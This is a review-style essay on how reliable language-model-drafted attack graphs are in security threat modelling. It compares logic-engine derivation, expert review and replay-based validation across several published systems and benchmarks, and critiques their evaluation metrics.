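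Sources for the individual steps would still leave the links between them unsupported. One document might describe an attacker taking over a car's entertainment system, and another might describe an attacker replacing the software on a gateway between two networks. Both could be accurate without showing that the entertainment system in the car being analyzed can write to that car's gateway. GARAGE records preconditions and postconditions when it extracts past events, but when it searches the knowledge graph for a new draft, it follows only relations that concern vulnerabilities and how attackers reach them. The expert may therefore find a good source for each of two steps but none for the link between them.

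### How reliable the error counts are

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored all the drafts, including its own, which received the highest average. To limit favouritism, Pi and colleagues kept drafting and scoring in separate sessions and required every model to use the same output format. They also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash score the 160 drafts for the Jeep and the BMW. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.84, where 1 means an identical order.

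This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gave every draft 20 points too many could still agree perfectly with a strict one. Pi and colleagues also pooled the drafts for the Jeep and the BMW, the cars with the lowest and highest averages, so judges who only placed most BMW drafts above most Jeep drafts would show a fair amount of agreement. The comparison covered the two overall scores, not the count of invented elements, and no human scored the drafts as a check. The figure of 76.9 percent could therefore be too high or too low, since a model judge may accept a plausible invention or reject a real but obscure protocol.

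The precision part of the knowledge score averaged 9.81 out of 20, but this does not support Pi and colleagues' inference that about half of the elements in the drafts cannot be traced to the retrieved texts. The score starts at 10, rises when a draft contains accurate details, such as the exact CVE, and falls only when it contains inventions. A draft with no exact details and no inventions would score 10, and so would a draft in which many of each cancelled out. The average shows that deductions slightly outweighed bonuses, but it cannot be converted into a proportion of traceable elements.

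### Drafts beside experts' own graphs

Two other studies compared generated graphs with experts' work, with more encouraging results. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous vehicles. Its graphs trace an error through the vehicle. For example, false signals sent to a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may make the software detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the car may then brake hard.

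Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 Thinking the full text of one research paper at a time and asked for a graph of the attack the paper described. They judged the results themselves and report that 65 to 70 percent of the graphs had no structural errors, 25 to 30 percent had one or two, and at most 5 percent had several. They recommend treating such a graph as a faithful first draft and following it with a "brief human quality assurance pass".

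Their paper-by-paper list is less favourable, with 19 of 35 graphs (54 percent) marked as free of errors. Three of those 19 have a note that an attribute has the wrong value, which is counted as an error in another graph. If those three are also counted as having errors, the share falls to 46 percent. Most of the remaining graphs have only one or two errors, so the drafts are still much cleaner than GARAGE's.

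The task was also easier because the model had the one document that described the attack, which GARAGE did not. Even so, some errors were generic details like those GPT-5.2 added in the Jeep case. In six graphs, the model wrongly included a mismatch between sensors or a step that combines their data, as many self-driving cars do. One of the papers behind these graphs involved no camera. Two other graphs ended in hard braking, which those attacks could not cause.

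A reviewer who knows the paper well will notice a camera that does not belong in the draft. Zhang and colleagues had that knowledge because they had already drawn their own graphs of these attacks. Someone who first meets the attack in the draft may see nothing wrong with the camera. The model helped to correct the human graphs in only four of the 35 cases. It did sometimes add a useful state that the experts had left out, which supports the argument that a draft can broaden an expert's view.

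Zhang and colleagues suggest generating two or three graphs and keeping what the graphs have in common. This should remove inventions that vary from one run to the next. It would not have helped with GPT-5.2's false start on the Jeep, which appeared in nine runs out of ten.

The second comparison comes from Alias Robotics, a company that develops a penetration-testing agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) presents G-CTR, which turns the agent's log into an attack graph, then uses game theory to calculate which path an attacker would prefer and where a defender should look. To test the graphs, two outside specialists annotated five logs of real exercises, and five language models drew graphs from the same logs.

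In the G-CTR results, the models found 70 to 90 percent of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. The paper's summary describes this as matching 70 to 90 percent of "expert graph structure", but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give no corresponding figure for edges, which could be much lower. Take a path of ten nodes and nine edges. If a draft lacks three nonadjacent nodes from the middle, it has 70 percent of the nodes but only three of the original edges. The drafting model has to bridge each gap with a new edge, and the reviewer needs to know whether that edge is valid.

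The figure also covers only omissions. It indicates how much an expert would have to add, most often stages of reconnaissance and final reporting. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention invented nodes but do not count them. They do describe some wrong labels. In one exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the expert had marked two, and at least one of the four was just part of the final report. In another, GPT-4o recognised that an interface was vulnerable but did not identify the flaw.

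G-CTR labels each node with the number of the log message it came from, so an expert reviewer can look up the message and check whether the event took place. Edges record only a start and an end, with no message number to look up. If part of the graph has no connection to the starting point, G-CTR adds an artificial edge before anyone sees the graph. A disconnected part may be a sign that the model did not know how the attacker got there, and the unsupported edge hides that sign from the reviewer.

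Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly use these graphs without an expert. G-CTR sends its analysis back to the agent. In one exercise, the agent succeeded in 6 of 14 attempts with a summary written by a model, 3 of 15 with a summary from a fixed template and 2 of 15 with no guidance. There were few attempts, but the results suggest that an imperfect graph can be useful to an agent that goes on to try the steps, since a wrong link only wastes some of its time.

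### How much work is left for the expert

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that G-CTR is 60 to 245 times faster than an expert. They compare the seconds a model takes to produce a draft with the 30 to 90 minutes an expert takes to produce a finished graph, and they leave out the time needed to review the draft. If an expert needed 45 minutes to draw a graph and 15 to correct a draft that took 20 seconds, using the model would be about three times faster. The 15 minutes is hypothetical, because nobody measured review time. Review could well take longer, since the specialists drew their graphs by replaying each log and reading it message by message, and a reviewer looking for missing steps would have to do much the same.

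The sensor study suggests that a generated draft can save only a modest amount of time for someone who already knows the attack. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to assess hand-drawn graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and 73 percent thought that an expert could draw such a graph in less than an hour. The specialists rated the hand-drawn graphs highly for correctness, but they did not review the generated ones, so their answers don't show that experts find a model's mistakes. A test of that would give experts drafts with known errors and count how many they caught. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pi and colleagues ran such a test, although both recommend expert review.

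Breadth is one of a draft's attractions, but it also gives the expert more to review. *ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) restricts a model to a published catalogue of 48 attack techniques against Kubernetes and gives it scanner data about the target system. This should prevent invented techniques, and on a deliberately insecure training system the model found 29 of the 30 documented techniques. But it proposed 449 uses of techniques, and a program that proposed the entire catalogue would have found all 30. At two minutes per proposal, an expert would need about 15 hours to review them, and reviewers with that much to read become less reliable.

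Wimbauer and colleagues had two language models, rather than experts, rate the model's descriptions of the techniques. One of the two had written the descriptions. The average rating was 6.62 out of 10. The same two models gave 7.13 to a light rewording of a correct description and 3.0 to a description of an entirely different technique.

Wimbauer and colleagues also observe that experts produce quite different threat models of the same system, depending on how finely they divide it and what they assume about the attacker. Two competent reviewers could therefore approve different versions of one draft. The three experts who prepared GARAGE's reference graphs settled their differences by consensus, and G-CTR had two annotators. Neither team reports how often its experts disagreed, which would give some idea of how reliable a single expert's approval is.

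## The view that a logic engine should derive every link

An arrow in a drawn graph comes without a reason, so two reviewers who disagree about it have little to settle the question with. Some researchers therefore let neither the reviewer nor the model decide the links. The model translates the prose into facts and rules, and a deterministic program derives the links from them. Every link can then be traced to a rule and to facts, as in MulVAL.

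*Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) gives the usual reason for having a logic engine derive every link. A language model that writes a whole attack chain from a prompt may leave preconditions unmet or put the steps in an impossible order. The paper describes AURORA, a system that uses the model only to translate attack techniques into PDDL and a planner for the reasoning. Cui and colleagues also rely on a planner, while Stevanovic and Wachter use MulVAL.

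An engine of this kind can add only the links its rules allow, but it will still apply a rule that is false. The case for this view therefore depends on how often the translation is right and how easily a person can spot a wrong one. Hou and colleagues' pipeline, some of whose mistakes appeared above, provides the most detailed evidence on both points.

### From a threat report to Datalog rules

Hou and colleagues turn a threat report into a list of attack units, each with preconditions, a behaviour and postconditions. GPT-4.1 extracts the units and GPT-5.2 repairs them. The reasoning that follows uses no language model.

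The pipeline depends on two fixed vocabularies. Hou and colleagues wrote both before the evaluation and refined them on five reports, which they excluded from the evaluation. One vocabulary has 16 classes of behaviour, such as "download" and "execute". The other has 139 templates for conditions, such as `host.vuln_present(host, cve)`, which means that a machine has a particular vulnerability.

GPT-4.1 first lists the attackers' behaviours in order and assigns each to one of the 16 classes. These classes, which the engine never uses, are meant to keep the steps at a consistent size. If a victim opens a PDF and then downloads another document, the pipeline records two steps, because opening a file and downloading one belong to different classes.

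The model then proposes preconditions and postconditions for each step twice, once from the neighbouring steps and the relevant passage, and once from the whole report. The second reading is meant to catch conditions that appear far from the step in the report. The pipeline merges the two lists, prioritises conditions that appear in both, and keeps only a few for each step.

The conditions are still phrases in ordinary English, which a Datalog engine cannot match unless the wording is identical. The model therefore rewrites each condition using the templates. It may not make up new templates, and it must split any condition that contains several states. It must also use the same name for the same machine, file or account throughout, so that later steps can match earlier ones.

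GPT-5.2 then checks the chain for preconditions without a source, conditions that no longer match the report, and alternative routes that the chain has merged. A repair stage changes only what this check flagged, and the whole cycle runs twice. The repair instructions allow a static condition, such as an installed program or an open network connection, to become an initial fact if the report supports it. They require any state that the attacker has to bring about, such as a downloaded file, to come from an earlier step.

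Finally, the pipeline converts each unit into rules. A unit with preconditions p₁ to pₘ yields one rule for each postcondition q:

```
q :- p₁, p₂, ..., pₘ.
```

A unit with three postconditions therefore produces three rules with the same body. The engine then works forward from the initial facts, as MulVAL does. If it derives the goal, it traces the derivation backwards to list the attack paths.

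### The false edge as a set of rules

Hou and colleagues' test flags a precondition that is neither an initial fact nor a postcondition of an earlier step. In the two-machine network, a model that relied on similar wording drew a false edge from code execution on the web server to a local account on the database. The test may miss this mistake, depending on how the model translates it.

| What the model writes | Does the test flag it? | Does the engine derive administrator rights? |
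|---|---|---|
| The two original steps, with nothing that produces the account | Yes | No |
| An extra step that produces the account | No | Yes |
| One name for both machines | No | Yes |
| The second step without the account as a precondition | No | Yes |

In the first case, nothing supplies `localAccount(database)`, so the test flags it. In the second case, the model has turned the false edge into a rule:

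```
localAccount(database) :- codeExecution(webServer).
```

Every precondition now has a source. The first step produces the code execution, the new rule produces the account, and the engine then derives administrator rights on the database.

The third case needs no false rule at all. Running code on a machine does usually amount to having a local account there, so a model could reasonably write:

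```
localAccount(X) :- codeExecution(X).
```

Here `X` stands for any machine. If the two machines have different names, the rule yields an account on the web server, which does not harm the database. If the model names both machines `victimHost`, the same rule completes the path. In the fourth case, the test flags nothing because it examines only the preconditions that the model wrote.

So the test measures whether a draft is consistent with itself. The translation still makes some errors much easier to see. The false rule in the second case is a single line, and an expert who knew the network would probably reject it at once. In CrystalBall's output, the same claim would have been one arrow among many, with no reason given. The shared name is harder to spot because each rule is acceptable when read alone.

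### Results on twenty reports

Hou and colleagues evaluated the pipeline on 20 public threat reports with 334 annotated steps. GPT-5.5 proposed these reference steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 and human reviewers checked them. A step that GPT-5.5 did not propose would be missing from the reference unless a reviewer noticed.

The pipeline fully recovered 300 of the steps, partly recovered 32 and missed two. With half credit for partial matches, its average coverage per report was 94.9 percent. Three earlier extraction systems scored 82.2, 81.1 and 42.6 percent. This is good evidence that the pipeline omits little, but adding steps that are not in the report does not lower the coverage score. The final chains contain 436 units, partly because the pipeline often divides one annotated step into several. Hou and colleagues do not count how many of these units correspond to nothing in the report.

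The scores for individual conditions do penalise additions. Precision P is the share of the pipeline's conditions that match the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's conditions that the pipeline found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision averaged 85.3 percent, recall 77.8 percent and F1 80.9 percent. Twelve reports scored above 80 percent, and the two lowest were just above 50. Because a condition counts only if both its template and parameters match, some of the apparent errors are differences in naming. For the Macma report, for example, the pipeline's name for one file did not match the reference's because one had an underscore where the other had a space.

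Recall was 81.1 percent for preconditions and 74.6 percent for postconditions. If a rule lacks a postcondition, the engine may miss a real path, but if it lacks a precondition, the step becomes too easy and the engine may find a path that does not exist. Neither the test nor the engine can detect the missing precondition, so a worse translation can make a chain more connected.

The engine derived the chosen goal in 19 of the 20 reports and found 34 paths in all. Seventeen reports had no unsupported preconditions left after the repairs, and the other three had four between them. Thirty-four units had no postcondition, because either the report did not describe the step's result or the pipeline could not express it in the vocabulary. These units produce no rules, so the engine ignores them, and the derived paths do not show that the report mentioned those steps.

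Reaching the goal turned out to be a poor guide to how accurate a chain was.

| Report | F1 for conditions (percent) | Unsupported preconditions | Paths found | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Panda | 94.2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Sodinokibi | 79.1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| XAgentOSX | 52.7 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Macma | 51.3 | 0 | 7 | Yes |

The only chain that failed to reach its goal was among the most accurate, and the least accurate chain produced the most paths. Exact matching exaggerates the errors for XAgentOSX and Macma, but the Macma chain also omitted one of the report's two infection routes, which the engine could not detect.

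### What the staged extraction contributes

Hou and colleagues compared the pipeline with a single prompt on four reports, and using a newer model for the single prompt hardly narrowed the large gap between them. With a single prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 47.4 percent and GPT-5.2 averaged 51.3, against 94.5 for the pipeline. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the shortest attack, with 73.0 percent for 12 annotated steps. It scored only 24.9 percent on the longest, which had 27 steps, and GPT-4.1 scored higher on that attack.

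Hou and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. The average fell to 79.9 percent without the repair stage and to 57.9 percent without the 16 classes of behaviour, which was not far above the single prompt. Deciding where one step ends and the next begins therefore mattered more than the repairs. The single prompts included the same vocabularies, so a list of classes is not enough if the model has to do everything else in the same pass.

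The pipeline did better on these four reports than on the other sixteen, where it averaged about 77 percent. Hou and colleagues did not run the single prompts on those sixteen, so the usual gap could be smaller. They also compared only the extracted conditions. They do not report how many unsupported preconditions the single-prompt chains contained, or whether an engine could reach the goal from them. The comparison is evidence for translating in stages, but it does not show how many false links the engine itself prevented.

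### An invented path and a broken one

The Sodinokibi report summarises the activities of several groups that spread the same ransomware. They got in by different means, including deceptive emails, remote desktop connections and companies that manage other firms' computers. The pipeline gave machines from different incidents the same name, `victim_host`, so a state that one group had achieved could satisfy a precondition in another group's attack, although the report does not present these activities as one attack.

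One of the resulting paths starts with malware distributed through a management company, continues with stolen remote desktop credentials and a local flaw that raises the attacker's privileges, and ends with the ransomware. The report supports each step separately but never describes them as a sequence. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the path is valid under the generated rules but may combine parts of different campaigns. In the two-machine network, the equivalent mistake is giving the web server and the database the same name.

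Such a path could help a defender who wants to know what a future attacker might combine, but it would first have to be checked against a real network, because the machines in it may never have belonged to the same organisation. The path is wrong as an account of what the report describes, yet the evaluation counts Sodinokibi among the 19 successes.

The Deep Panda report led to the opposite result. The attackers used Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), which can control Windows computers remotely, to run scripts on other machines. The pipeline correctly made a WMI connection between the machines a precondition of this step. The report does not describe how the connection was established, presumably because the network already allowed it. Hou and colleagues consider the connection a static condition that belonged among the initial facts.

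GPT-5.2 noticed that the precondition had no source, but the repair was wrong. It added a bridge step under which two machines on the same subnet, a subdivision of a network, have a WMI connection:

```
net.lateral_access(victim_host, target_windows_host, WMI) :-
    net.same_subnet(victim_host, target_windows_host).
```

The chain also did not establish that the machines were on the same subnet, so the engine could not apply the bridge rule and stopped before the attackers' scripts reached the second machine.

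The unsupported-precondition test understates this failure. It counts only one unsupported precondition, the shared subnet, although the bridge step and the two steps after it are all impossible. The later steps pass because the test checks only whether an earlier step lists the right postcondition, not whether that step can happen. The engine adds a postcondition only after it has satisfied the whole body of the rule, so running it is a stronger check for this kind of error than running the test alone.

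If the repair had also added the shared subnet to the initial facts, the engine would have reached the goal and the evaluation would have recorded a success. The bridge rule would still have been doubtful, because being on the same subnet does not by itself give an attacker the credentials to control another machine. Hou and colleagues warn against adding a fact merely to make a goal reachable, and they recognise that a model may introduce bridge states that keep a chain connected without full support from the report. A repair stage that looks for broken connections is particularly prone to this, because it can restore a connection with a plausible invented fact as well as with a true one.

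*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) suggests giving less of this work to a model. It compares a deterministic validator with Gemini 3.7 Flash as a reviewer of argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the claims in a text support one another. The experiments plant defects in human-annotated graphs, including references to nonexistent items and claims that support each other in a circle. The paper argues that a model reviewer cannot serve as a gate however many defects it finds, whereas a validator can guarantee the result for these kinds of defects.

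A program can also find unsupported preconditions with certainty, by checking each precondition against the initial facts and the earlier postconditions. Hou and colleagues use a program to count the unsupported preconditions in the finished chains, but they rely on GPT-5.2 to find them during the repairs. A program could have listed them all before each round, leaving the model only the harder task of deciding what the report supports.

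However, no validator would have caught the Sodinokibi error. The same paper argues that nothing checks a property that the data format doesn't declare, and an attack unit has no field for the campaign it belongs to. If Hou and colleagues added that field, a program could reject any path that crossed between campaigns, provided the model assigned the steps to campaigns correctly.

### Where the initial facts come from

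A team using this method on its own network would take the initial facts from the network's configuration. The threat reports came without configuration data, so Hou and colleagues inferred the facts from the reports. They included static conditions that a report supported or reasonably implied, such as the presence of a vulnerability, and left out anything the attackers had to achieve.

This is a sensible way to check whether the extracted steps fit together, which was their stated purpose, but it does not show that the method can distinguish a vulnerable network from a safe one. The goals were end states described in the reports, so a correct chain should reach all 20, though a pipeline that left out most of the preconditions might have reached them too. A more demanding test would remove a fact that the attack needs, such as the vulnerability it exploits, and check that the engine no longer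 reaches the goal. Hou and colleagues report no such test.

The words "reasonably implied" also leave room for judgement. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of language models in legal reasoning, sets a stricter standard, under which annotators may call a statement entailed only if the contract guarantees it, without drawing on legal knowledge or common business practice. By that standard, the Deep Panda report would not justify inferring a WMI connection before the attack, because it mentions only that the attackers used WMI. Many other chains would also break wherever a report leaves an assumption unstated. A looser rule allows general knowledge about networks, but that knowledge can also add generic details to a draft that are false of the target.

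The rules have a similar problem, because they come from the same text and the same models as the facts. A single misreading of a passage may produce both a false rule and a fact that satisfies it. One safeguard would be to accept a path only if separate domain knowledge, such as rules written by experts, also entailed it. This check would reject a path that depended on the false rule about the database account, since no expert would have written that rule. But it would also reject real attacks that the experts had not yet described, and somebody would have to write and maintain the expert rules, which is the work that teams hoped to avoid by using a model.

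### Adding a constraint solver

*NeuroLog* (Rawat, 2026) divides the work similarly for a different task, finding memory errors in C programs, and gives the model less to translate. An ordinary parser extracts structural facts, such as which function calls which. The model reads one function at a time and fills in a fixed set of relations, recording, for example, that a line adds two numbers or that a condition guards a variable. About 30 Datalog rules then combine the facts across functions. Each finding comes with a derivation that traces it to facts about particular lines of code.

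The Datalog rules establish only that a value an attacker controls may reach a dangerous operation. To find out whether it can, NeuroLog passes each finding to Z3, a constraint solver. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions simultaneously, or shows that none exist. In Rawat's main example, a program reads a length from a file and adds one before reserving memory. The solver has to find a 32-bit number for which

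len + 1 < len

The largest 32-bit number is a solution because adding one wraps it around to zero. If the conditions along the way had ruled that number out, the solver would have found no solution, and NeuroLog would have moved the finding to a secondary list with the reason attached.

Unlike Rawat's method, MulVAL and Hou and colleagues' engine add facts without checking whether they contradict each other. Rawat does not apply the method to attack graphs, but a solver could in principle reject a path that required one machine to run two incompatible versions of a program, even if every step's preconditions were met.

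NeuroLog rediscovered eight published flaws. It also found five errors, four of them previously unreported, in the current code of libarchive, a library for compressed files. The library's maintainers have merged several of the fixes. Facts written by a model can therefore support correct conclusions about real software, at least when each fact concerns a few lines of code in the model's input, but threat reports seldom provide such direct evidence.

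Rawat writes that "wrong facts cannot be recovered downstream", but also argues that the fixed set of relations makes the model's mistakes appear as missed flaws instead of invented ones. This is only partly true, because the format prevents the model from making up a new kind of relation but not from adding a false entry to an existing one. The prompt, not the format, requires every fact to correspond to a real line of code. Omissions can also cause false alarms. If the model overlooks a condition that protects a variable, the solver has one fewer constraint, and an impossible error may look possible. A missing precondition has the same effect in an attack graph.

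Both kinds of mistake occurred in the evaluation. In the XML library libxml2, the model recorded an addition but not the type of its result, which one of the rules needed. NeuroLog missed all six places where a published flaw occurred until Rawat added a rule to compensate for the missing type. The omission could be detected because the flaw was already public, but nothing would reveal a similar omission in unfamiliar code.

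The false alarm came from the video software FFmpeg. The solver accepted a finding that depended on a text length being negative, although the program calculates the length from two positions whose order makes that impossible. A second model failed in five attempts to write a file that would trigger the error. Rawat then ran FFmpeg on three sample files and recorded the range of each variable's values. With those ranges as extra constraints, the solver moved the false alarm to the secondary list, along with other findings that together made up 13.2 percent of those it had previously classed as feasible. Some of the others may be real, because an attacker can supply values outside the ranges recorded from three ordinary files.

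## The view that a step counts only when it has been reproduced

Running the program exposed the false alarm in FFmpeg. Some security researchers require this kind of test for everything a model proposes. They consider an attack step a guess until someone has carried it out in a controlled environment and observed its effect.

XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* puts the view most briefly, as "plausibility is not proof". XBOW sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its products. A model infers how a system probably behaves from what it has read, but it doesn't observe the system. XBOW concludes that even perfect reasoning would not replace a test. A separate program has to check for an effect, such as a delayed reply, an outgoing connection or access to data that should be out of reach.

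In one of XBOW's examples, an AI agent suspected a database flaw in Z-Push, a mail synchronisation server, because the server's responses resembled those of systems with known flaws. A separate program then sent requests that would delay the reply if the agent was right, and compared the response times with those for harmless requests. XBOW reported the flaw only after the delay proved consistent.

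XBOW also writes that a vulnerability exists only if someone can exercise it against a real system. This definition is reasonable, and a successful test is strong evidence that the flaw exists. But one attempt may fail because the tester made a mistake, even if an attacker could succeed, so a team that deletes every unreproduced step from its attack graph may delete real ones.

### A crash as proof

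The American defence research agency DARPA used a rule of this kind in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness, a small program that passes input to the software under test. The definition covers flaws the organisers had planted and any that nobody knew about. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the software crash or otherwise misbehave, and the organisers then verified that it did.

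The separate verification mattered because only 61.8 percent of the proofs from one finalist, Theori, were accurate, according to a 2026 analysis of the competition by Cen Zhang and colleagues. Most of the seven finalists had accuracy rates above 80 percent. Theori's invalid submissions came mostly in bursts on a few challenges.

In the AIxCC semifinal, a team received credit for a repair only if it had also submitted its own proof of the flaw. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final because it disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. Instead, they tested each repair against every team's proofs. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a proof could therefore also expose a competitor's incomplete repair.

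Three teams submitted some repairs without a proof of their own. They limited the number of these repairs and held them back, in one case until half an hour before the deadline. Two of these teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, had by far the least accurate repairs, at 31.7 and 23.3 percent. Cen Zhang and colleagues again attribute most of the errors to bursts on a few challenges, so the missing proofs may not explain the low accuracy. The penalty for inaccurate repairs moved Theori from second place to third.

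According to the final results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and produced repairs for 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists three of those repairs as having no proof, so a rule that required proof would have discarded useful results.

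Under this rule, the organisers left five further projects out of the scoring because they had no harness, though a flaw in one of them would be just as real. The five included the encryption library OpenSSL and the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices.

A proof depends on the configuration too. In one of DARPA's examples, the code contains a flaw that no input can reach until a change of settings enables that part of the program, so the flaw counts only after the change. Likewise, an attack step that worked at one company could be impossible at another running the same version of the same software.

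### From 64,132 functions to 144 reproduced flaws

DARPA's organisers supplied the harnesses, but Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, have a language model build the test environment as well. OpenAnt is a tool for finding flaws in source code, released by Knostic, where both work. It applies five filters, the last of which is reproduction. They ran it on eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress.

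| Filter | What decides | Functions or findings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64,132 |
| Outside input can reach the function | Ordinary program analysis | 2,281 |
| The function is exposed to attack | Claude Sonnet 4 | 586 |
| The function appears to contain a flaw | Claude Opus 4 | 376 |
| A simulated attacker could exploit the flaw | Claude Opus 4 | 190 |
| A test reproduces the flaw | A test that Claude Sonnet 4 writes | 144 |

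The model simulates the attack only in its reasoning. It must take the position of an outsider who has a web browser but no server access or administrator password. The model tries several approaches and records where each one fails. An attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.

For the final filter, the model writes a test script and the configuration for a container, an isolated environment that OpenAnt deletes afterwards. The test must return one of five verdicts within two minutes. If it produces an error, the model receives the error message and can correct its work up to three times. The whole evaluation cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first filter.

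Most of the reduction in false alarms came before anything ran, when the simulated attack removed 186 findings. Reproduction removed another 46. Nobody tested the 186, so the evaluation can't show how many of them were real flaws that the model wrongly rejected.

The simulated attacker would also be a poor filter for an attack graph. In the two-machine network, flaw B requires a local account on the database. An outsider with only a browser has no such account, so the model should reject the flaw. But an intruder may gain the account in an earlier step, and a graph has to include flaws that become useful only after such a step.

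Some of the 46 findings that failed the final filter may be real flaws. The test was inconclusive for 24, broke down for eight and was blocked for one. It did not reproduce the flaw in the other 13, but the environment may have been at fault. Korda and Evron accept that some real flaws need several cooperating services or precise timing, which an automatically built container may not provide. The success rate also varied with the kind of flaw. OpenAnt reproduced 16 of 18 flaws in the handling of files and their locations, but only 2 of 6 that let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. A team that kept only reproduced steps would therefore lose some kinds of attack more often than others.

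Korda and Evron treat the 144 reproductions as a lower bound on how often the simulated attack was right, which holds only if every reproduction is genuine. The same model writes the environment, the attack and the script that reports the result, so it could choose weaker settings than real users have, or imitate a flaw without reaching the project's own code, as one test program in *PoC-Gym* did. Korda and Evron describe no separate check of the environments and do not report how many of the 144 flaws the projects' maintainers accepted.

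### Replaying an attack in order

Testing flaws one at a time would not expose the false edge in the two-machine network. A tester could reproduce flaw A on the web server, then set up an account on the database and reproduce flaw B there. Both steps would pass, even though the first does not lead to the second.

Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) replay the steps together in *CyberClear*, a benchmark in which a system reads a defender's logs, with no hint about what happened, and reconstructs the attack as a graph. It contains 450 attacks, 318 with one step and 132 with several. The logs average 531,000 characters per attack. Claude Opus 4.8 drew the reference graphs from the attackers' logs, which the tested systems do not receive. GPT-4o and human experts then checked the graphs.

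Chen and colleagues also built a system for the task, CyberProvenance, which divides the work among three agents. The first reads the logs in pieces and stores the evidence in a shared memory. From that evidence it proposes a sequence of steps, with their dependencies, and assigns each step an ATT&CK technique.

The second agent looks up what each technique requires, such as an operating system or a level of access, and replays the steps on isolated virtual machines. For a single step, it uses Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests for ATT&CK techniques. For steps that depend on one another, it uses CALDERA, a program that runs them in sequence and extracts the facts that later steps need from each step's output. Monitoring programs record the resulting processes, file changes and network connections.

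The third agent compares the replay with the proposed graph and the original evidence. It accepts the graph only if every step worked and agrees with the evidence. Otherwise it revises the unreliable steps, keeps the validated ones and sends the graph back for another replay.

Each replay starts from a saved copy of the machines in their original state. Chen and colleagues accept a dependency between two steps only if it is based on facts produced in the current run, so a password left over from an earlier attempt can't make a later step work.

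In the two-machine network, such a replay would run code on the web server and then try to exploit flaw B on the database. The second step would fail because no earlier step had produced an account there. It would fail even if the model had omitted the account from the list of preconditions, an error that Hou and colleagues' test does not detect. The replay would find the error only if the test network kept the two machines separate and started without a suitable account. CyberProvenance builds its networks from predefined templates, so whether they meet these conditions depends on the template.

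A successful replay is also weak evidence that a step belongs in the graph. Atomic Red Team's tests are designed to make known techniques work on a suitable machine. If a model invented a step but chose a real technique for it, the test could still succeed. An analyst would have to compare the step with the original logs to catch the invention, and a team drawing a graph of possible future attacks has no such logs.

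### What running the steps contributed

Chen and colleagues had another language model, GLM-5.2, score the graphs from 0 to 1 in five ways. The strict score measures how far a graph gets before its first mistake. If the reference has N steps and the first K are right and in order, the score is

K / N

If all N steps are right but the graph then adds U unsupported actions, the score is

2N / (2N + U)

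The five-step attack on the payroll records, with its impossible login at step 3, would score 2/5, or 0.4. A correct version with one invented action added at the end would score 10/11, or about 0.91. An invented step in the middle therefore lowers the score much more than one at the end.

The detail score compares the entities, links and attributes in the two graphs. It falls when the generated graph contains items that match nothing in the reference, so it comes closest of the five scores to measuring invention. The table gives these two scores and the average of all five, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the underlying model. AgentScope-V2 has the highest average of the other systems, and its agents exchange evidence without running any attack steps.

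| System | Strict | Detail | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberProvenance | 0.634 | 0.612 | 0.721 |
| Without running the steps | 0.549 | 0.520 | 0.647 |
| Without the shared memory | 0.558 | 0.524 | 0.652 |
| Without revision after feedback | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.690 |
| AgentScope-V2 | 0.611 | 0.571 | 0.681 |

Replaying the steps made the largest difference to CyberProvenance's score, though the shared memory mattered almost as much. Without replays, CyberProvenance scored lower than AgentScope-V2. The experiment shows that CyberProvenance relies on replaying the steps, but leaves open whether a system that was better at reading logs would need to replay them.

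It is also unclear how the replays help. A failed replay is supposed to improve the graph by prompting a revision, yet removing the revisions lowered the scores less than half as much as removing the replays. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They score only the finished graphs and do not report how many steps failed in the test environment or how many of the failed steps had really happened.

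Their main example does not settle the matter either. In that attack, a Python program started a command shell, and the shell started two further programs. A rival system linked the Python program directly to one of the two and falsely linked that program to the other. CyberProvenance drew neither link. But the defender's log already recorded which program had started which, so someone could have corrected the graph by reading the log carefully, without a replay.

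Even with replays, multi-step attacks remained harder. CyberProvenance averaged 0.87 on attacks with one step and 0.73 on those with several.

### Systems that nobody can safely attack

Chen and colleagues run their replays only on private networks with no outside connection, and they forbid destructive actions. A company can usually copy a web server under those conditions, but completely copying a car, a hospital or a chemical plant is much harder, and a test on the real thing could injure someone. A wrong attack graph could also do the most damage in these settings.

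Testers can often run part of such a system. The projects in DARPA's final included software used in healthcare, and the competing systems analysed copies of its code. A crash in the copy shows that the code has a flaw, but not whether an intruder could get the necessary input to that code in a particular hospital, because the copy contains none of the hospital's network. Similarly, a tester may take control of a car's entertainment system on a workbench and still not know whether it can send commands to the brakes in the complete vehicle.

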